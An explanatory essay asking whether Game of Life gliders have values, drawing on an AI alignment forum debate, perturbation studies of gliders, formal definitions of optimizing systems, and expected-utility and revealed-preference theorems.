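# Do gliders in the Game of Life have values, and can it be proven that they do not?

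## The glider and the question about its values

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of finitely many states and all update together by one fixed local rule. The British mathematician John Conway devised it in the late 1960s, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. Someone chooses which cells start alive, and the rule determines everything after that. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

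Most people would say that a glider has no values, but explaining why is harder. The glider is a good test case because the physics of its world is fully known, and the complete rule fits in a sentence or two. So if two people disagree about whether a glider values anything, they disagree about what valuing is or about which of the known facts are relevant.

### The rules and the pattern

Every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live in the next generation. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead in the next generation. Enthusiasts shorten this to B3/S23, for birth on three and survival on two or three. All cells change at once, so the counts come from the old grid.

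Here is a glider over four generations, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one. Each frame shows the same sixteen cells, and all cells outside them are dead.

```
 gen. 0     gen. 1     gen. 2     gen. 3     gen. 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
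```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have one live neighbour and die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one just under the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. Each later step also kills two cells and adds two. By generation 4 the original shape is back, one cell further right and one cell further down. None of the five cells now alive has been alive the whole time, so the arrangement has moved without any cell moving.

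The glider has four phases but only two shapes, according to *Glider* on LifeWiki, a reference work that Life enthusiasts maintain. This is because generation 2 is generation 0 flipped over the diagonal it travels along and shifted. That operation is a glide reflection, and the name "glider" comes partly from it. The glider moves a quarter of a cell per generation, and the fastest any influence can spread in Life is one cell per generation.

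Richard Guy, a mathematician in Conway's circle, found the glider in 1969 while the group was following another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, by hand. At generation 69 he saw a fragment moving across the board and called the others over to see a piece that was "walking". Conway later said he wished he had named it the ant. People therefore described the glider in animal terms from the first sighting, well before anyone had argued for or against doing so.

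Gliders can appear without being designed. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimates in *Finding gliders in the game of life* that a random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance per cell of containing the five cells of a glider. This excludes gliders that form later from debris. The center also describes a set-up with two sensors on a diagonal. If a glider starts on that diagonal and the way is clear, one can run the rule forward and derive that it will cross the first sensor and then, 100 generations later, the second. This is possible because Life is deterministic, meaning that the state of the whole grid at one moment fixes its state at the next. The same glider in the same surroundings will therefore always behave the same way.

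### Where the glider ends

The rule is stated in terms of cells and neighbours, not gliders. A person watching the screen sees a moving object, but the grid has no built-in boundary between an object and its surroundings, so anyone who wants one has to add it.

Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, defines "glider" in steps, adding requirements until the definition matches what people mean by the word. He starts with a glider-shaped set of grid points, then requires the points to be live. A glider lasts through time, so he replaces the five live cells at an instant with a numbered series of snapshots. The order then comes from the numbers rather than the glider, so he links each snapshot to its successor instead. He also requires linked snapshots to be consecutive in time and the rule of Life to turn the first into the second. Any shapeless mess of cells evolving by the rule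 would still qualify, so he adds that the shapes must recur in a fixed cycle, which for the glider has length four.

Steinhart asks what it would mean to say that gliders really exist, without taking a side on whether they do. His construction matters for values because a claim about what a glider wants, or what is good for it, needs a subject, and there is more than one candidate. The obvious candidate is the five live cells, but they turn into the next phase only if the cells close around them are dead. Since the dead cells do as much to produce the next phase as the live ones, one could count them as part of the glider too. One could also ask whether the glider at generation 4 is the same individual as at generation 0, given that no live cell has lasted from one to the other. If it isn't, then "the glider continues" describes a succession of short-lived patterns, and it is unclear whose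 continuation is supposed to be good.

Gliders can be parts of larger patterns that compute. Patterns called guns emit gliders at regular intervals, and LifeWiki notes that gliders can carry information over long distances. A glider that arrives at a given place and time can stand for a 1, and its absence for a 0. Colliding streams of gliders can then act as logic gates. Steinhart lists logic gates among the patterns of Life, along with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Life is computationally universal, which means that for any computation a digital computer can carry out, some starting pattern on an unbounded grid will carry it out too.

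This limits what a verdict on the glider can show about other patterns in Life. If some program running on an ordinary computer had values, there would be at least a strong case that a vast pattern in Life running the same program had them too, unless the material the computer is made of matters. A proof that nothing in Life can have values would therefore prove much more than anyone in the dispute about gliders has asserted, since that dispute concerns only a pattern of five cells.

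### Where the question comes from

The question came up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In late February or early March 2022, a thread called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* opened on the online forum LessWrong to discuss a series of debates organised around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. One participant challenged those who thought alignment achievable in small steps to show that they could align something simple with human values before claiming to do the same for a powerful AI.

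The participant's main example was the planarian, a small flatworm with a modest range of behaviour. The participant asked what test would show that an AI's decisions agreed with a planarian's values. If that was still too hard, the test case could be gliders, and the task would be to build a process that generates starting positions for Life in which "the inferred values of gliders" are respected for as long as the pattern runs. The participant insisted that this was not a straw man, because a general method for working out values has to give an answer in edge cases too. The answer might well be that gliders don't matter at all, but the participant wanted to see the reasoning because the same reasoning would later be applied to other creatures, and eventually to people.

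The participant also asked how such a method would get its answers. It might subject an organism to every possible input and interpret the responses, which for an animal could amount to torture, real or simulated, or it might read the values off the organism's nature without such trials. These options roughly correspond to a behavioural test for goals, which uses only what a system does in various contexts, and a causal-structure test, which uses how its parts produce what it does. The participant also allowed that there might be many methods that disagree about worms and gliders but agree almost perfectly about more complex organisms. That would be tolerable, but if the methods disagreed about complex organisms too, someone would have to be able to tell which one was right.

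Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered with a scheme for aligning an AI with gliders. The scheme trains the AI by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 at each step at which the glider moves forward and −1 whenever something has disrupted it. He expected the participant to object that he had simply picked the glider's values for it, and he agreed that he had. Gliders cannot supply the rewards that would define their values. Shah said he thought mainly about alignment with humans because humans can supply rewards to the systems they train.

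The choice of goal is not the only arbitrary part of Shah's scheme. A glider returns to its original shape only every fourth generation, so a reward at each step needs a list of the phases that count as progress. Whoever writes that list has answered Steinhart's question, at least for training. Shah's remark concerns only who can define values for a machine to learn. His reply does not rule out that a creature unable to hand out rewards might still have something at stake.

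Charlie Steiner, who also writes on alignment, was more favourable to the idea of a demonstration, though his example was *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. He thought a decent alignment scheme run on the worm ought to produce a universe full of well-fed worms, and he would take that as a fair sign that nobody had blundered badly, as long as we accept that we are not getting "some notion of values independent of an act of interpretation". On this view, the worm's values, unlike its length, depend on an observer interpreting it as a creature that values things.

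The claim about proof came later. On 5 June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In a comment below it the participant who had raised gliders took them up again, and asked for the least ambitious alignment result that people could achieve at the first attempt and know they had got right. The comment set out three possibilities:

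1. One proves that an aligned AI would be indifferent to what happens to the system in question. Gliders were the example. If they have no coherent values, the comment went on, we should be able to prove that they have none, and such a proof would be a fundamental result that took in a theory of internal experience.
2. One proves that an aligned AI would preserve the status quo, neither harming the system nor helping it. Planaria or bacteria might be like this, if their values already coincide with reproductive success.
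3. One proves that the AI would act on everything the system's values amount to once they are fully worked out and made coherent, which is what people would want for themselves.

The participant thought there was a real chance of achieving the first two for toy systems.

One person objected that even though gliders have no values, it doesn't follow that we should be able to prove it. Claiming that we could, they said, might even conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which connects consistent preferences among gambles with maximising a utility function. They also asked whether the proof was meant to come from the glider's actual causal structure and not just from its behaviour. They added that having no values and having no inner experience seem logically distinct, even if the two are connected in the glider's case.

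The same person said that planaria have no values either, which is why they don't communicate any. The person contrasted them with cats, which can learn to signal hunger by jumping onto a particular surface, and which turn out to value unsurprising things: food in the mouth and no irritating noises.

### Four things "values" might mean

The people in this exchange use one word for several things. At least four need separating.

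A system may *behave as if it had a goal*, meaning that describing it as aiming at something helps an observer predict what it will do. A thermostat fits this description, since "it is trying to keep the room at twenty degrees" summarizes when the heating comes on. Shah's reward scheme describes the glider in the same way, with forward motion as its goal, and leaves open whether the glider has a goal in any stronger sense.

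A system may *have preferences*, meaning that some outcomes rank above others by the system's own standard, not that of the person describing it. The appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern concerns values in this sense, and the phrase "coherent values" apparently does too. "Indifferent" can describe three situations that are easy to confuse. A glider might have preferences and rank every outcome equally. It might have no preferences, and so no ranking at all. Or an AI might be indifferent to the glider, which is a fact about the AI. The comment under *AGI Ruin* describes the AI's indifference in its first possibility, then gives the glider's lack of values as the thing to prove.

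A system may *have a good of its own*, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. An oak needs water and suffers from blight, though few people think that it wants anything. Steiner's well-fed worms and the talk of "neither harming nor helping" a bacterium are also examples of this sense. If a glider has a good of its own, a collision that destroys it is bad for it, whether or not anything in the glider ranks survival above destruction.

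Finally, a system may *have experiences*, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. The worry about torture presupposes such experiences, and the promised "theory of internal experience" would have to explain them.

Something can have some of the four without the others. The thermostat behaves as if it had a goal, but hardly anyone credits it with experiences. A person who is awake but completely paralysed has experiences and preferences, but an observer would see almost no goal-directed behaviour. So a proof that gliders lack one of the four would not settle whether they have the other three, unless a further argument linked them. The participant seems to assume such a link between values and experience, and the objector doubts it.

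The claim that a glider has no values is really four claims, one for each sense of the word. It is a further claim that, if a glider has no values, someone can prove it. The objector holds that behaviour may be too weak a basis for such a proof, and suggests that causal structure might be a better one. Steiner's condition applies to all of these claims. If values exist only relative to an interpretation, anyone trying to prove that a glider has none must first say which interpretations are allowed.

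## What a glider does when it is disturbed

Anyone who credits a glider with a goal has to fit the goal to the glider's behaviour. An undisturbed glider gives little evidence for any particular goal, because it only travels along its diagonal, and it would do that whether it were aiming for a distant cell, aiming to keep moving, or aiming at nothing. Disturbing it might distinguish these cases. A glider aiming for a distant cell should get back on course at least sometimes, and one aiming to keep moving should have some way of holding together.

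### Deleting one cell

The glider in the first diagram has live cells at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), where x counts to the right and y counts downward, both from zero. We delete the top cell, (1,0), and run the rule.

```
 gen. 0     gen. 1     gen. 2     gen. 3

. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    . . # .    . # # .    . # # .
# # # .    . # # .    . # # .    # . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .
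```

In the damaged pattern, (0,2) has one live neighbour and dies. The other three cells survive, and (1,3) comes alive because the row of three lies directly above it. Every cell of the resulting zigzag has two or three live neighbours, so all four survive, and births at (1,1) and (2,3) turn the zigzag into a solid rectangle. The two middle cells of the rectangle have five live neighbours and die, while (0,2) and (3,2) come alive on either side. This leaves a ring of six cells called a beehive. It never changes again, because each live cell has exactly two live neighbours and no dead cell has three.

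The other four deletions from this phase also stop the glider permanently. Without (0,2), the pattern becomes a motionless two-by-two square. It vanishes in two generations without (1,2) and in three without (2,2). Without (2,1), it spreads out and settles into four blinkers, which are lines of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical.

Losing a fifth of its live cells is a large change for any pattern, though. A gentler test leaves the glider whole and changes only the cells next to it.

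### Sixteen million surroundings

In 2014 Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, published an exhaustive version of the gentler test. He treated the glider as a self-producing system, so he counted the dead cells it depends on as part of it. In either of its shapes, the glider's five live cells touch 17 dead ones, so his glider covers 22 cells. The 24 cells immediately around those can each be live or dead, which gives 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings.

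Beer placed each of these around each of the glider's two shapes, left the rest of the grid dead, and ran the rule for one generation. Rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement doesn't affect whether the glider survives, so the two shapes represent all sixteen versions of the glider (two shapes, four orientations, two mirror images). The glider counted as surviving if a complete glider, including its dead border, was there afterwards.

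Nearly all the surroundings destroy it. Beer calls the shape with three live cells in a line, as in generations 0 and 2 of an undisturbed glider, the wedge. It survives 72,440 surroundings, or 0.43% of them. The shape in generations 1 and 3, which he calls the rocket, survives 22,496, or 0.13%. The survivors do one of four things:

| What the glider does next | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
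| Keeps its heading but skips a phase | 21,112 | 0 |
| Reverses its heading | 43,008 | 0 |
| Turns onto the other diagonal | 0 | 7,040 |
| Total survived | 72,440 | 22,496 |

So the wedge reverses direction in about three-fifths of the surroundings it survives. A glider that skips a phase keeps its heading but no longer occupies the cells it otherwise would have. The glider never compensates for the change later, and it stays on its new course until something else disturbs it. Beer found that an experimenter who resets the surrounding cells at every generation can take a glider from any of its sixteen states to any other in at most four generations. The glider's heading therefore depends on what last disturbed it, so the heading is poor evidence of any destination.

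Beer next let the surroundings evolve by the rule after the first step instead of setting them by hand. Of the wedge's 72,440 successes after one generation, 4,458 still had a glider after two generations, 2,362 after five, and 2,241 after more than ten. Those 2,241 are about one in 7,500 of the surroundings he started with. From the second generation on, the gliders that lasted moved exactly as undisturbed gliders do.

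Life enthusiasts have devices for turning gliders. In every case Beer examined, the device destroys the glider and makes a new one several generations later, though someone watching might think the original glider had changed course.

The low survival rates alone don't show that gliders have no goals. Counting all surroundings equally means that about half the neighbouring cells are live, which is far more crowded than the sparse debris a Life grid usually settles into. Most random arrangements of matter around a person would be fatal too, yet people have goals. The rare cases where the glider survives are better evidence. If the glider had a destination, we would expect at least some of the survivors to head back towards it, but none do.

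### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something perturbs it on the way. One of its examples is a program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next few steps correct for the change and the final answer is the same, whereas most programs would crash or print something wrong after a change like this.

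Flint applies the definition to whole systems and doesn't require any one part to do the optimizing. A tree qualifies, since it grows towards its full size even after losing branches, and he sets aside the question of whether it intends to. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes but a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with barriers as well. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a small push it follows a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one.

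He also gives ways to compare optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it push the ball uphill, but no change that small to a valley without a robot would send the ball uphill.

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turned these two measures into definitions for Life. They had to deal with a problem that is easy to miss in Flint's physical examples. A glider on a given grid has only one future, so asking what it would do in other circumstances means nothing until someone specifies how to put it there. Krakovna and Kumar specify this with an operation they call instantiation. It takes a pattern p, a context c (another state of the grid), and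 a mask m that marks the cells the pattern will fill:

```
c_m(p)(i,j) = p(i,j)   if m(i,j) is true
              c(i,j)   otherwise
```

The pattern's cells replace the context's cells inside a mask. By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells and every cell that touches them. For a glider, these are the 22 cells that Beer counted.

A target is a set P of grid states. A pattern is robust for P within a set of contexts C if the grid eventually reaches some state in P from every context in C in which the pattern is placed. The pattern's basin of attraction for P is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more the pattern looks like an optimizing system.

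Krakovna and Kumar's main positive example is the eater. LifeWiki's *Eater 1* describes the smallest one, a motionless pattern of seven live cells. When a glider hits it in the right way, the glider disappears and the eater returns to its original shape four generations later. Suppose P contains only the grid with the eater alone on it, and C contains grids with gliders approaching along the right line, spaced widely enough for the eater to recover between them. Then the eater is robust for P within C, much as the ball is robust for reaching the bottom of its valley.

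But the eater's basin is narrow. Krakovna and Kumar originally claimed that the eater could deal with any spaceship (a moving pattern) travelling towards it. They revised the example after a commenter objected that the eater only works on gliders, on one particular diagonal and perhaps in one particular phase. A larger eater in the Life Lexicon, a glossary of Life terms, can destroy gliders on four adjacent lanes. Another commenter said Life patterns are generally fragile, and listed as an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell.

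Krakovna and Kumar compare the glider to Flint's satellite because a disturbance can redirect either one, and neither then returns to its original path. Beer's counts support the comparison and, if anything, suggest that the glider is less robust, since a small push rarely destroys a satellite.

This verdict depends on the choice of target. If the target is only that a glider exist somewhere on the grid, the glider is trivially robust in every context, because the definition requires only that the grid reach the target at some time, and a glider is there at generation 0. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter version in which the grid must enter the target set and stay in it. That removes the trivial success, but it still doesn't test whether the original glider lasts. A collision may destroy one glider and produce another, and a set of grid states that contain gliders doesn't distinguish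 the new glider from the old one. Distinguishing them would require something like Steinhart's linked series of snapshots.

### Hard cases for the definition

Krakovna and Kumar say that the block, a motionless two-by-two square, is not an optimizing system, and compare it to a bottle cap, which stays where it is. But if one deletes any single cell of a block, the gap has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back in the next generation. The block therefore repairs a kind of damage that the glider never repairs, at least in the phase worked through above. The formal definition doesn't capture this repair because it varies the surroundings and leaves the pattern intact. If one started from the three-cell remnant and took the whole block as the target, the block would look rather like a tiny optimizing system. However, a single live cell next to a block can disrupt it. Whether a pattern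 counts as robust depends heavily on which disturbances one tries.

If you add one or two live cells to an empty grid, they die and the grid is empty again. Krakovna and Kumar first accepted this as a case of optimization, but then noticed that every finite pattern passes the same test, since you can always add a few cells that will die far away from it. The glider would then be an optimizing system too, so they withdrew the example. A commenter thought they need not have withdrawn it, because the pattern and the distant cells could be treated as two optimizing systems that never interact.

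The trouble seems to come from the rule of Life. Margolus (1984) points out that someone looking at an empty area can't tell whether it was empty one step earlier or held a few isolated cells that have just died. In Life many different grids lead to the same next grid, so some convergence on a common outcome happens whatever pattern is present. A definition of optimization that is meant to describe the pattern has to subtract this background convergence, and the definition of robustness has no term for it.

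Krakovna and Kumar's example of retargetability is the glider gun. The gun sits at the centre of the grid, and each of the four possible goals is to get a glider into a different quadrant. Rotating the gun aims it at another quadrant, and it succeeds in every context made up of motionless patterns that lie clear of the gun and its line of fire. So the gun is retargetable for the four goals. The rotation may change many cells, but it counts as a small change if we measure size by the length of the shortest description.

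But the same argument works for a single glider. A glider rotated by a quarter turn travels into a different quadrant, and motionless patterns away from its path do not affect it. By this definition the glider is as retargetable as the gun, although someone outside the grid has to aim both. Krakovna and Kumar's other example, a pattern that implements a Turing machine, is more impressive. One can change the machine's output by changing the input on its tape, which is a small change by any of their measures. They suspect that this kind of retargetability may conflict with robustness, because a context that alters the tape will also alter the target.

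Both definitions need a measure of size, and Krakovna and Kumar leave open which to use. Counting states works badly on an infinite grid. The set of all grids that contain a glider and the set of all grids that contain an eater are both infinite and equally large, because every other cell is free to vary. Krakovna and Kumar also consider the length of the target's shortest description. But "any grid at all" is about as short a description as "the empty grid", even though the first is the easiest possible target and the second is among the most demanding. Without a measure of size, "a small target set" has no exact meaning, and one can always gerrymander a target to fit whatever a pattern does. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of a group that studies the theory of agents, says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. It lists gerrymandered targets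 among the cases that a good definition would have to handle.

### Is robustness enough for a goal, or even needed?

Even if someone solved all these measurement problems, it would still be unclear whether a robust pattern has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that robustness can't be enough. His main counterexample, which is close to Flint's ball in a valley, is a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there. The same goes for a pendulum coming to rest.

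The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions, but Bedau describes pendulums that meet most of them. A pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band meets the condition that at least two independent variables govern the system, if the band's length changes with the temperature. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has the required two independent restoring forces. Nagel later required the system's own structure to produce the balance between disturbance and correction, as a steam engine's governor does, so that dismantling the system would destroy the balance. Bedau replies that the marble in a bowl meets this condition too, since smashing the bowl destroys the balance. An eater would also meet it, since its recovery depends on how its seven cells are arranged.

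One response is to accept that the marble is an optimizing system, as Flint in effect does. He places the ball, the tree and the robot on a scale of increasing robustness, and says that optimizing systems form a wider class than goal-directed agents. The wiki page also counts simple attractors as optimizers, though it focuses mostly on agents. This is a reasonable definition of optimization, but it means that being an optimizing system isn't enough to give the eater a goal. Bedau adds that if robustness were all there was to having a goal, a malfunctioning device would have the wrong goal. If a thermostat were stuck at 35 degrees, its goal would be 35 degrees, and we could no longer say that it was failing. He attributes this problem to defining goals without mentioning value. If he is right, robustness can't explain how a pattern comes to have values, because we would already need some notion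 of value to say which robust patterns have goals.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure degrees of goal-directedness rather than looking for a cut-off. Persistence is how much more often than chance a thing moves towards its goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is how much longer its path becomes when it starts further away, compared with a perfectly directed path. They tried both measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and on a person following heat to its source. Nobody seems to have calculated them for a glider, but if the supposed goal is a particular cell, a glider would probably score low, because one that starts on the wrong diagonal misses the cell and one knocked off course shows no bias towards it. Lee and McShea don't offer their measures as a test of whether a system has a goal at all, so a low score would not show that the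 glider has none.

A low score would settle the question only if having a goal required robustness, and it probably doesn't. Lee and McShea recount an old objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. The Grail doesn't exist, so it can't send back signals that correct a seeker's path, and the search would fail from any starting point, yet the seekers certainly had a goal. A sailor adrift without oars also wants to get somewhere, though she has no tendency to get there.

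A glider's behaviour can't rule out that it has a destination and, like the sailor, no means of steering towards it. But its behaviour can't support this either, because the rule of Life is the same at every point of the grid. A glider moved a thousand cells to the left, along with everything around it, behaves exactly as it did before, so nothing it does could favour one location over another. If someone gave the sailor oars, she would row, and the direction she rowed in would be evidence of where she wanted to go. Beer's tables cover every arrangement of the 24 cells next to a glider, and none of them gives it a means of steering towards a destination.

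## What expected utility theorems say about a pattern's preferences

The sailor adrift without oars has a goal because she would rather be ashore than at sea. That is a preference, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a mathematical result about preferences. The person who objected to the idea of proving gliders valueless suggested that such a proof might violate this theorem. The theorem is compatible with a glider that has no preferences, and also with one that is indifferent to everything. A better argument, close to the objector's, is that we can rule out little by watching what a system does.

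### The theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem in the 1940s. It starts with an agent's preferences among all lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent these preferences.

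Write A ≼ B if the agent finds B at least as good as A. If it also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent between them, and if not, it strictly prefers B. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C the rest of the time, where A and C may be lotteries themselves. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
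3. Continuity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
4. Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p above zero, A ≼ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≼ pB + (1−p)C.

The preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

```
A ≼ B   exactly when   EU(A) ≤ EU(B)

where   EU(L) = p1·u(O1) + p2·u(O2) + ... + pn·u(On)
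```

and p1 to pn are the probabilities that the lottery L gives to the outcomes O1 to On. The function is unique up to positive affine change. That is, another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some constants a and b, with a greater than zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, because each new value is four times the old one plus one. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we can't use these numbers to compare how much two agents care about something. Even if a glider and a flatworm both had utility functions,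 the theorem would give no way to weigh the glider's destruction against the worm's.

The axioms do exclude some preferences. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than draw one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people would rather draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500 than from 100 of which 34 pay $2,400, when the rest pay nothing. The first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can meet both requirements, and the two preferences together violate Independence.

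### Why a valueless glider does not violate it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that there are preferences, so it can't be used to determine which objects have them. The Stanford entry uses "agent" only for things capable of deliberation and action, and treats a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another. Someone who thinks a glider makes no such judgements can still accept the whole proof.

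An outsider could supply a ranking for the glider, such as one that counts a grid as better the more live cells it has. If this ranking were extended to lotteries in the right way, it would satisfy the axioms and have a utility function. But someone else could just as easily supply the opposite ranking. *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, points out that an ordering of states can be used to describe a system even if the system contains no representation of that ordering. The theorem applies equally to both rankings and doesn't show whether either belongs to the glider.

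If a glider has no preferences, its preference relation is empty, so no option is at least as good as any other, or even as itself. This violates Completeness, which requires A ≼ A. By the theorem, no utility function represents the empty relation, as we would expect.

Total indifference is the opposite case, where A ≼ B is true for every A and B. Completeness and Transitivity hold because they only require statements of this form to be true. Continuity holds with any probability, and Independence holds because both of its sides are always true. The utility function assigns the same number to every outcome. So the theorem also allows for a glider that has preferences in the formal sense but cares about nothing.

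The objector might answer that the glider behaves as if it were maximizing something, and that this is enough. To maximize u is to end up with an option that has at least as high a value of u as any other option available. Let g be the current grid and φ(g) the grid that the rule of Life produces from it. The only option is φ(g), so its value is the highest available:

```
options from g = { φ(g) }

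highest available value of  u  =  u(φ(g))
highest available value of −u  = −u(φ(g))
```

The glider therefore maximizes any utility function u, as well as its negative. For example, a glider heading into an eater maximizes both a function that ranks its survival highest and one that ranks it lowest.

This argument can't rest on determinism alone, because it would then also rule out preferences in a chess program. A chess program running on a reliable computer makes only one move from a given position and internal state. It still makes sense to ask which move it prefers, because the rules of chess allow perhaps thirty moves and the program compares some of them before playing. Those options come from the rules of chess, not from the physics of the computer. The only rule that applies to a glider is the rule of Life, which allows one next grid, so anyone who thinks a glider has options needs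 to explain where they come from.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, whose reward scheme for gliders came up earlier, had written about a more general version of this problem in 2018. He argued that everything looks like an expected utility maximizer, whether or not it pursues goals. He was replying to some people in AI alignment who had argued that a sufficiently capable AI would look like an expected utility maximizer and would therefore pursue goals.

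His proof uses a policy, which specifies the action an agent takes after every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy, define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it misses a point each time it does so. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction noticed a gap. If the policy calls for an action that ends the run, an agent might score more by departing once, so that the run continues and it can collect points later. The fix is to award 0 from the first departure onward, so that only histories that follow the policy throughout get 1.

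To write this out for the glider, we have to decide what counts as an action. The simplest choice is to let each new grid be the "action" and to score whole histories of the grid:

```
U(g0, g1, ..., gT) = 1   if g(t+1) = φ(g(t)) for every t from 0 to T−1
                     0   otherwise
```

The glider's actual history scores 1, the maximum. But so does the history of an eater, a block, an empty grid or any random pattern, because the function only tests whether the grid followed the rule of Life. A history scores 0 when cells come alive or die in violation of that rule, and no pattern could have produced such a history.

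We can make the function more specific to gliders by using Beer's tables. We treat the surrounding cells as the glider's observation and count seventeen possible results after one generation: the sixteen states of a glider, and destruction. For each arrangement of the surrounding cells, the function assigns 1 to the result that Beer found and 0 to the other sixteen. Nearly all arrangements destroy the glider, so under this utility function it nearly always prefers destruction to the other results.

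Any system can be described as a utility maximizer using this construction, so the description doesn't show that the glider wants to be destroyed, or wants anything. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always takes the action labelled "A". Each maximizes a utility function built this way, but neither seems to have preferences in the everyday sense. He also considers defining a preference by how the agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, but objects that the same definition could apply to a thermostat or a rock. Someone who replies that a rock can't choose then has to define choosing in a way that includes the AI but not the rock.

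Using the construction to give a glider values is a problem whichever histories count as options. If only histories that obey the rule of Life count, each starting grid has just one, so the glider maximizes every function. If impossible histories count too, the glider maximizes U and not its negative, but only because it obeys the rule.

Shah's critics mostly accept the mathematics. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between satisfying the axioms and being goal-directed. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She thinks the arguments describe a force towards goal-directedness, which is a weaker claim than saying they entail it. Such a force could matter for an AI that notices and removes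 its own inconsistencies, but a glider can't do either.

Another response is to limit what a utility function can be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a deterministic setting in which an agent acts at each step, and considers values over only the state of the world at one final time. This rules out Shah's function, which depends on the route taken to that state. Suppose an agent goes to X from one starting point and to Y from another, though it could reach either state from both. If only the final state matters, the agent can't strictly prefer X or Y. It could still be indifferent, so a constant utility function fits its behavior. The restriction makes no difference for a glider, because each starting grid leads to only one final state, which is the best available under any utility function.

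### What choices can reveal

Economists who try to infer preferences from behaviour have also had to deal with the constant function. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what consumers buy instead of what goes on in their heads. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first. He required such choices to be consistent, so that she doesn't also buy the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

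Suppose that on Monday bread costs 1 and milk costs 2. A shopper spends 5 on one loaf and two bottles of milk, though two loaves and one bottle would have cost only 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends 5 on two loaves and one bottle, though Monday's basket would now cost 4. If she always prefers more food, Monday's purchase implies that she strictly prefers the basket with more milk, since she could have bought the other basket and some extra food. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies that she strictly prefers the basket with more bread. No utility function that increases with the amount of food is consistent with both purchases.

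In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods if and only if the list contains no contradictory cycle of this kind, however long. The condition that utility rises with quantity is essential because without it a constant function would fit every list, since a shopper who is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

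A purchase tells us about a shopper's preferences only if she could have bought something else. If the shop sells one basket at one price and she has to take it, we can infer only that the basket is at least as good as itself. A glider never has an alternative either, so it passes Afriat's test trivially, because it makes no choices that could be inconsistent.

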